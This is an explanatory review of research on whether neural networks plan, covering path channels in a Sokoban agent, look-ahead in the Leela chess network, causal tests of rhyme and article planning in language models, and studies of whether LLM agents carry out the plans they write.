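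However, a failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Bush and colleagues used the same kind of information to redirect the player on more than 90% of attempts. They blocked the whole short path and repeated the change at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the player's current square. The other squares still contained the old plan, which may have cancelled the change. A success rate therefore applies only to the intervention method and levels tested, and researchers should report both alongside it.

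### How the network builds a path

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the network's weights. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers examined all 96 channels and concluded that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store parts of the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the player will push a box right from there.

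The network builds paths with kernels, the small grids of weights that combine a square with its neighbours. If a box is at one end of a clear row and its target is a few squares to the right, the network first marks "right" at the box and near the target. Some kernels then copy the mark forwards from the box, one square at a time, and others copy it backwards from the target until the two parts meet. A second set of kernels starts a turn by copying a mark into the channel for another direction. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

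Walls and targets stop a path by adding negative values to the path channels. The kernels that extend paths also spread these negative values. If a path runs into a dead end, the negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, and another path can then take over. This is a form of backtracking, in which a search program returns from a dead end to try another branch.

Two open paths can also conflict. In a level the researchers built, the player could push a box down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths were active at first. At the square where they split, each direction reduces the strength of the others, so a small advantage grows. Suppose "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and each loses half of the other's strength at every update. After three updates, "right" has fallen below zero, while "down" is still at about 0.29. The real calculation is more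 complicated, but the result is similar. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active.

This competition would be a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this problem by storing the direction of the later push in separate long-term channels, which don't compete with the short-term ones. After the first box has moved on, that direction passes into a short-term channel.

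The researchers confirmed much of this account with interventions. When they repeatedly replaced the path channels' values with values from a network that had seen only the previous board and had no earlier memory, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. So most of the memory that matters for solving levels is in the path channels.

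Changing the path channels directly also worked better than using the earlier probes. By the best-case measure, it redirected boxes 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the probe, and the player 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7%. At least some of the probe's failures therefore came from how researchers had changed the memory, not from the memory's lack of influence on the agent's moves. The researchers think the player's score is still low because these channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

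The researchers couldn't explain 21 of the channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels. They also don't know why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets that are up to 10 or 15 squares away, instead of spreading in every direction.

### Whether this counts as search

The same research group has described this network in three ways. In 2024, they doubted that it searched, because they had not found values assigned to individual plans. In the 2025 paper, they described "a transition model and value function" and presented the mechanism as learned search. A later version of that paper, retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes the network mainly in terms of those parts. The comparison with a value function remains in the discussion but is more cautiously worded.

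The disagreement is mainly about what counts as a value. The strength of a path's activity determines whether the path survives, as a value would. Negative activity also spreads back from a dead end, much as a search program passes a low score back up its tree. But the strength of the activity doesn't reflect the path's length, even though the network lost points for every step in training. The network tends to choose shorter paths because they connect to the target first. This is useful, but it differs from estimating how much reward each path will bring and picking the path with the most.

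The network therefore meets one definition of planning and arguably misses another.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Forms a sequence of future actions | Probes and path channels show connected paths | Yes |
| Evaluates plans by their consequences | Blocked paths disappear and others replace them | Yes, at least for obstacles |
| Lets the plan guide its actions | Changing the stored path redirects boxes | Yes |
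| Holds several candidates | Two paths can be active at once | Yes, for a few updates |
| Selects the plan with the highest predicted value | The stronger path wins, but strength doesn't reflect length | Doubtful |

The first three conditions come from Bush and colleagues, and the evidence for them is strong. The last two are part of the 2024 definition of search. Someone who accepts the strength of a path as its value can say that the network searches, and someone who requires a prediction of reward can say that it doesn't, even if they agree on every measurement.

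An experiment could make the last condition easier to judge. Suppose a box has two routes of equal length, but one makes the player walk much further to get behind the box. A network that compared the total number of moves should choose the route with less walking, even when the other connects first. If it chose whichever route connected first, competition between paths would describe it better than search.

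### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban has no opponent, and researchers trained the Sokoban network partly to study planning. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built to win. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but researchers can remove the search and study the part of the network that suggests moves. This policy network receives a position, passes it once through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. Without search, it is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

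In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the chess network Leela considers later moves during a single pass through the network. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to give checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so their results apply to positions where looking ahead is especially useful.

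Leela stores separate information for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could use activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran the original position again with the activity for one square in one layer replaced by the activity from the altered board. If the correct move became much less likely, that square had contained information important to Leela's choice.

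The square where the player's second move would land, which is the rook's square in the puzzle above, was unusually important. Replacing the network's activity for that square in one of the later layers reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. Excluding the first move's square and the square the researchers had altered, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

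Attention heads pass information between squares, and the researchers also found one that often passes this information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing just that one of the head's 4,096 connections reduced the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Removing the other 4,095 together usually had much less effect. A simple probe could also predict where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

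These results are good evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. They are also relevant to the disagreement between Carlsmith and Garfinkel about networks with fixed weights. Leela's policy network gets no extra computation time, so it couldn't plan in Garfinkel's strict sense, but it seems to have enough layers for some planning in the looser sense.

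The role of the opponent is less clear. The square of Black's reply had little separate effect, perhaps because the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

### Testing for more than one future

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead along alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B. Leela gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. If Leela looks ahead along both lines, then damaging its information about the later move in line B should make it more likely to start line A.

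This often happened, and it also worked the other way round. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found seemed to pass information back along each line of moves separately, so information about two possible futures can influence the same choice.

The test is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two futures. The move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes B's first move less attractive will make A's first move more likely. Leela could produce this result by estimating how good each line is and choosing the better one, or by recognising two promising patterns, each of which makes its own first move more likely.

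Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth move, or the seventh counting the opponent's replies. The traces became weaker with distance and varied greatly with the kind of position. For example, one attention head mattered more when checkmate was near, and another when it wasn't. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

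Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced parts of Leela with simpler approximations whose pathways are easier to follow. They traced tactical considerations along these pathways and checked them with interventions. They describe Leela's reasoning as parallel, which fits the design of its final stage, where the network scores all possible moves at once. Parallel processing could help a network evaluate several lines in a single pass, but a network can also process several moves at once without following any of them far ahead.

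### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activity from each of Leela's layers directly to its final stage to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the winning move, but the full network chose another.

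They called these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. The winning move was usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues, they found similar signs of look-ahead. The square of the second move was still unusually important, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

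The last layers appeared to favour safer play. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity in a late layer so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had failed before the change and failed 129 that it had solved.

The network was not trained to make these mistakes. It learned to copy the choices of Leela's tree search, which chose the winning move 99.4% of the time when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. A general preference for safe moves probably helps in ordinary games but hurts in unusual positions that require a sacrifice.

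It is less certain that the change simply let Leela use an answer it had already found. With the change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help with some of them even if it hadn't looked ahead.

These puzzles show that a network can contain a process that looks ahead without that process determining its move. Someone who saw only Leela's moves might conclude that it hadn't detected a checkmate two moves away, even when there is evidence inside the network that it had. But that evidence isn't enough to predict that Leela will play the winning move. Researchers also have to find out what else influences the choice and when those influences outweigh the look-ahead.

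## Testing for unspoken planning in language models

Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, and a language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, in much the same way. The model passes the text so far through its layers, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This procedure doesn't require the model to work out how a sentence will end before starting it. Yet language models write couplets that rhyme and make sense, and programs that run, and both seem to need some preparation.

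A model can plan openly by writing out its steps first. Latent planning happens in the model's activations and doesn't appear in its text, so researchers have to examine those activations to detect it.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training scores a language model on how well it predicts each next token, so it may seem to have no reason to prepare for later ones. But attention heads can look back at the activity from earlier positions, which means that work done at one token can help with another. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how training can encourage this. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j, training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce

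ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

Only the first term concerns the next token. The others reward the model for computing things at position i that will be useful later.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's activity might contain information about future tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

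To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained some models "myopically", removing the later terms from the training signal. Myopic training doesn't reward pre-caching, so if a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

The first test used a task that is easier with preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and usually has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead give the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. When p was 1%, about 90% of those sines were never needed, but the ordinary model computed and stored them anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

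On ordinary text, by contrast, small models such as GPT-2 did little pre-caching, though it became more important in larger models, such as one with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Google's Gemma 2, the information that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead tended not to be pre-cached.

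Neither explanation shows whether a model plans. The model that stored sines prepared without having a goal. A model that has already chosen a later word may use it to choose the next token, in which case even myopic training could produce the behaviour.

### A predictable future is not a plan

Many earlier studies trained probes to read future tokens from a model's activity and treated success as a sign of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that these studies look for a goal but not for reasoning about how to reach it. They give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read several later numbers from the activity at "6", but the model only has to add 2 each time, so the probe's success wouldn't show that the model plans.

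How far ahead a probe can predict also depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's activity mostly contained information about the next few tokens in computer-generated text that follows a simple grammar. In a path-finding task, the activity contained comparatively more information about tokens further ahead.

A probe's success is stronger evidence of planning if the same prediction can't be made from the text alone. After reading about a quarrel between friends, for example, a careful reader might expect a later event to change their relationship. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, compared probes with text-only predictors on 2,000 stories by four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. They divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world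 of the story. At the end of an event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how common each type was overall. But they were clearly better than the two text-only predictors only for the next event.

Jung and colleagues then pushed OLMo's activity towards or away from events that change relationships. A strong enough push raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but the same method gave no comparable control over Gemma. Even the OLMo result is weak evidence of a plan, because the researchers pushed at every token and the model could have responded to each push as it came.

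### Two causal definitions

Two groups have proposed stricter definitions of planning. Both definitions require researchers to change a model's activity and see what it then writes. They also rely on features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from the model. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for planning. Let yₙ be the token the model is about to write and yₘ a later token.

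- **Future-token encoding:** a feature that is active before yₙ promotes yₘ, meaning that yₘ is among the tokens whose probability the feature would raise most.
- **Precursor influence:** when researchers subtract that feature and let the model write again, yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ no longer appears.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature promotes the later token yₘ but matters only immediately before the model writes it. They label a case "can't say" if yₘ is already in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there, or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

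For a model to count as planning, Hanna and Ameisen require it to have a representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

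| | Nainani and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must represent | A specific later token | A later token or concept |
| Effect on the later word | Removing the feature removes the word | The representation causes the word |
| Effect on the words before it | They change | They change in a way that suits the later word |

The main difference is in the last row. Suppose removing a "rabbit" feature makes a model replace its sentence about hunger with a sensible one about the weather. This could meet Nainani and colleagues' condition, even if the original sentence had not been leading up to "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen would want evidence that the original words made "rabbit" a better ending. Their condition is harder to measure, because it requires a way to judge whether a context suits a word.

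The definition by Nainani and colleagues is also stricter because it requires a change in a token between yₙ and yₘ. It therefore can't apply when yₘ comes immediately after yₙ, so a literal reading excludes Hanna and Ameisen's main example.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

In that example, the prompt is a statement that someone who studies living organisms is a biologist, followed by "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model needs some information about the noun before writing it.

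Hanna and Ameisen tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. Cases that need "a" are less informative, because "a" is much more common and a model can get them right by choosing it regardless of the noun.

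The researchers traced which features influenced the choice in the 14-billion-parameter model. The words about financial records activated features for accounting and "accountant". Those features then activated others that promote the word "an", which the model wrote next.

They tested this account in two ways. In cases the models had answered correctly, they set the features for the planned noun to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where the article was "an". In cases the models had got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, and performance on "an" improved greatly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed without this change. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

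The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "accountant" features while preventing the model's other features from responding, the effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore can't be explained more simply as a direct one, like the effect these features might have on any word that often appears near "accountant".

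Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single two-word unit. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, which uses the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" because the answer is 1, and "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored phrase. Some smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They had information about the later word but did not use it to choose the earlier one.

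Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect of nouns on articles in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", they calculated the average difference in activity at the question mark between questions about each noun, then added that difference to the model's activity on other questions. Pushing a model towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often. However, the activity at the question mark may already contain information about the article, so adding the difference could affect the article directly rather than through the noun. This result is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the tests on "accountant".

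### The rabbit at the end of the line

To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate only the word that follows. Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer span, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and fit the words before it. A model could improvise the second line and find a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

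Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise.

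Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end with "habit". The words before it also changed, from a comparison ("like a starving") to "a powerful". In the original run, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". This meets Hanna and Ameisen's second condition as well as their first, because the planned word helped select a phrase that could lead to it.

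To see whether timing mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one position after another. Only the change at the line break affected the ending. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

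This is strong evidence that a word represented at the line break can control a whole line, but weaker evidence about how often the model plans when nobody interferes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. They say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes.

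### The same couplet in smaller models

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes and makes some sense. But the researchers examined each token in turn and found no feature that met both of their conditions. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sounds in "grab it" and for compulsion, which the words "had to grab" suggest. The researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

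Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on rhyming a second line with each of 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line, but the model mostly used them only as it approached the end of the second. Features marking that position then made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound.

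At the end of the first line, the researchers then weakened the features for the original sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, so the researchers tested whether these new words led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the altered line, kept the intervention in place, and had the model finish each. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, which suggests little backward planning.

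The researchers found signs of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in ordinary stories, larger models sometimes adapted the preceding words to make a natural phrase. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Maar and colleagues concluded more positively that implicit planning starts in models with 1 billion parameters. To test for backward planning, they took a couplet whose second line the model had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. For example, a model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick" would have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". All 23 models produced the original rhyming sound more often than chance.

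Maar and colleagues' test can detect a small tendency that Hanna and Ameisen's test would miss. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which might hide a modest benefit from better-chosen words. But Maar and colleagues' test can also pick up links unrelated to planning. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, which could easily end in "light" even if the model had not prepared a rhyme.

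### Finding where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues also tried to redirect the rhyme. To change a couplet from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain", they calculated

s = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

and added s at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in some of the weakest rhymers. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

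The position matters because changing the activity at the last word may be little different from changing the word itself. Replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt would make any model that rhymes produce a different ending, whether or not it planned. The line break contains no word to rhyme with, so if rhyme information there affects the ending, the model must have worked it out or copied it.

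In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information a probe could detect at the line break with the information the models used. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activity at the line break than from the tokens that followed. This didn't extend to ordinary text, where probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on how common each word was.

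To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui prepared pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the model's activity at one position in the first prompt with the corresponding activity from the second, and counted how often the second line of the couplet then rhymed with "fear".

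In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the line break in one layer redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The 95% confidence interval was wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, replacing the activity at the line break had close to zero effect, although replacing it at the last word before the break often worked. So those other models seem to keep using information from the word they have to rhyme with, even when the line break contains the same information.

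In early layers of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the last word before the line break redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stopped working, and replacing the activity at the line break worked instead. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the word to the line break. Replacing only the information those heads carried between the two positions redirected the rhyme in 57% of samples, nearly as many as replacing all the activity at the line break.

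This shows that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break, but not that it chooses a word in advance and writes the line to lead to it. The model may have copied only the sound it has to match and used it at the end of the line. Ma and Rui measured the rhyme but not whether the earlier words suited it. They also say that further tests are needed to establish whether the model uses this information in normal operation or responds only when someone changes it. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence about the earlier words in a related model, Gemma-2-9B. Two of its attention heads carry rhyme information into the second line, but they usually affect the choice of token only towards the end of that line.

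The most recent of these tests used the smallest models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the "rabbit" result in four open models. In the test closest to the original, three of the models had to write the whole last line of a four-line poem, and Jacopin added a feature for a different rhyming word at the line break before it. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma-2-2B, that word became the first word of the line 703 times, while the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" was the added word.

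Jacopin had selected the features for their power to make the model write a word immediately, so they might have been the wrong kind. Another experiment therefore used no features and instead replaced all the activity at the line break in Gemma-2-2B with activity from a poem that was identical except for the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. An effect of 1.4% would have been large enough to detect. Jacopin interprets these results as limiting where the original finding applies, not as refuting it.

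| Study | Models | Effect of changing activity at the line break | Do earlier words lead up to the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changes the rhyme | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No planning features found | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Not tested separately from the end of the first line | Little evidence |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Pronounced only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | More than chance in all |
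| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6B | Doesn't change the rhyme | No sign of it |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters doesn't use the line break and Gemma-3 with 27 billion does. Ma and Rui don't know which difference in design or training is responsible.

### Competing targets in code

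Nainani and colleagues also studied short programming tasks and found both planning and improvisation in the same model. They used 60 tasks that had been solved by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which was trained further to follow requests. Their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the results for the other 36 were unclear.

In one planning case, the program had to sort pairs by their second item. Python counts from 0, so the second item is number 1, and the model wrote a sorting command that ended with a "1". Several tokens before that "1", the model wrote a comma, and a feature for the "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified which item to sort by.

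In another case, the program had to compute a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The tuned model had features that promoted the "2" in (n + 2). The base model, without the further training, had these features too, but it also had features that promoted a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They describe this as a choice between competing plans.

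In this example, the earliest feature that met both conditions was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instruction to write a function. That word comes before the prompt mentions the tetrahedral number, and these models process each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the feature can hardly be a plan for that formula. A feature can therefore meet both conditions without being a plan, perhaps because it affects the output in some unrelated way. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with features that promote one relevant token along with several unrelated to the task.

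The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Nainani and colleagues suggest that further training improves planning without creating it. With so few tasks, though, the planning ones may simply have been harder.

### What a planned word leaves out

In the four-box maze, an agent that represented "box B" at the first junction would have a goal but not yet the plan "left, then right". Similarly, a feature for "rabbit" specifies the word that should end the line but not the words that lead to it.

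Hanna and Ameisen are aware of this difference. They describe planning as reasoning about which actions an agent must take, and in which order, to achieve a goal. They require that the goal shape the preceding words, which is meant to capture that reasoning. This requirement excludes a goal that has no influence until the last moment, but a model could meet it without representing any sequence, by choosing each token to fit a line that ends in "rabbit". Similarly, a walker can head for a church tower by choosing a direction at each corner, without working out a route.

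Both definitions also omit comparison. The evidence that models compare options is that they sometimes represent more than one candidate, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit" and "habit" and the base version of Gemma-2-2B did with "2" and the minus sign. In both cases, suppressing one candidate let the other determine the output. The candidates compete, but the model needn't predict how good each result would be. The stronger candidate might win only because the prompt suggests it more strongly, much as one path suppresses another in the Sokoban network.

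Nainani and colleagues say their definitions are not meant to be complete. The definitions work well for the narrower question of whether a later word influences earlier ones. To test whether a model evaluates candidates, researchers could make a candidate's quality depend on something further ahead. For example, a prompt could ask for a couplet whose first line ends in either "stone" or "glass", and forbid all the common rhymes for "stone". A model that predicts the consequences should choose "glass". Researchers could then look for both candidates before the model writes the first line, and check whether removing the model's information about the forbidden rhymes makes "stone" more likely again. The list of forbidden words should be new each time, so that the model can't rely on a familiar pattern.

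### Which models these results cover

The causal tests on couplets cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with at most 70 billion parameters. Much stronger models now exist, and failures in a model with 2 or 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about what the stronger ones can do. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with model size in the Qwen-3 family, and that forward planning developed first.

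Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* provides some evidence from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its method translates a model's activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the method produced descriptions of a plan to end on "rabbit" before the model had written the line. These descriptions are easier to read than features, but training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. Like a probe's output, such a description is evidence that the model represents the word. To establish that Opus 4.6 writes the line to end on that word, researchers would also have to change the representation and see whether the rest of the line adapts.

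## Checking whether written plans guide an agent's actions

Language models may plan inside their activations, but agents built on them often write out a plan before acting. Such an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and then sees the result. For example, an agent that has to serve a hot potato in a text game might write "take the potato from the fridge, heat it in the microwave, put it on the table", which looks like deliberation.

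An agent's written plan may be impossible to carry out, for example if it requires taking a potato from the fridge and the potato isn't there. The agent may also write a plan and then do something else. Or it may carry out every step, but would have done the same without a plan. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the plan is valid, whether the agent follows it, and whether the plan caused the actions.

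### Testing plans against a hidden model

A plan is valid if each action is possible when the agent reaches it and the last one achieves the goal. A program can check this if the task has been described in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each action requires and changes. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked the results against PDDL versions that the models couldn't see. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and finding beds for hospital patients, and ten of the 50 had no solution.

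The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They used six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three ways of running an agent step by step, which gave 1,800 episodes.

| | Complete plan first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks solved, best configuration | 31 of 40 (78%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised, all configurations | 22 of 240 (9%) | 10 of 120 (8%) |

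Most failures came from attempting an impossible action, which immediately ended a step-by-step episode. The step-by-step agents could have looked up the whole task, made a complete plan and then carried it out, so the environment didn't force them to do worse. But they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the most likely cause of the lower scores is that agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

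These figures don't show the best that language models can do, because the researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning, and much stronger ones now exist. Earlier work they cite found that reasoning models plan markedly better, although o1-preview, one of the first, recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

A valid plan shows that a system can produce a correct sequence of actions, but not how it did so. In one group of tasks, a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. It can pick up two balls, carry them across, drop both, go back and repeat. Moving ten balls this way takes 29 actions, as many as the longest plan in this group requires, but the robot never has to compare two sequences of actions.

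A model might also remember a published solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving objects random names and inventing two of the five kinds of task. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) includes Mystery-Blocksworld, a version of the block-stacking problem with disguised names. A model that solves new problems may still have learned to copy a planner's choices without searching. And an invalid plan can come from careful deliberation, as when someone plans a journey from an old timetable.

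### How often agents follow their plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) reports how often agents follow the plans they write. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, ignoring extra actions in between.

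| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs that kept to the plan, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text game | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Using simulated websites | 42–68% |

Agents followed long plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Requiring agents to carry out every step would by itself lower the rate for longer plans. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's decline, from 37% to 21%, was close to this example, but the other two models' rates fell faster.

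The exact percentages are uncertain because it is often unclear whether an action matches a step. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the program was about the same.

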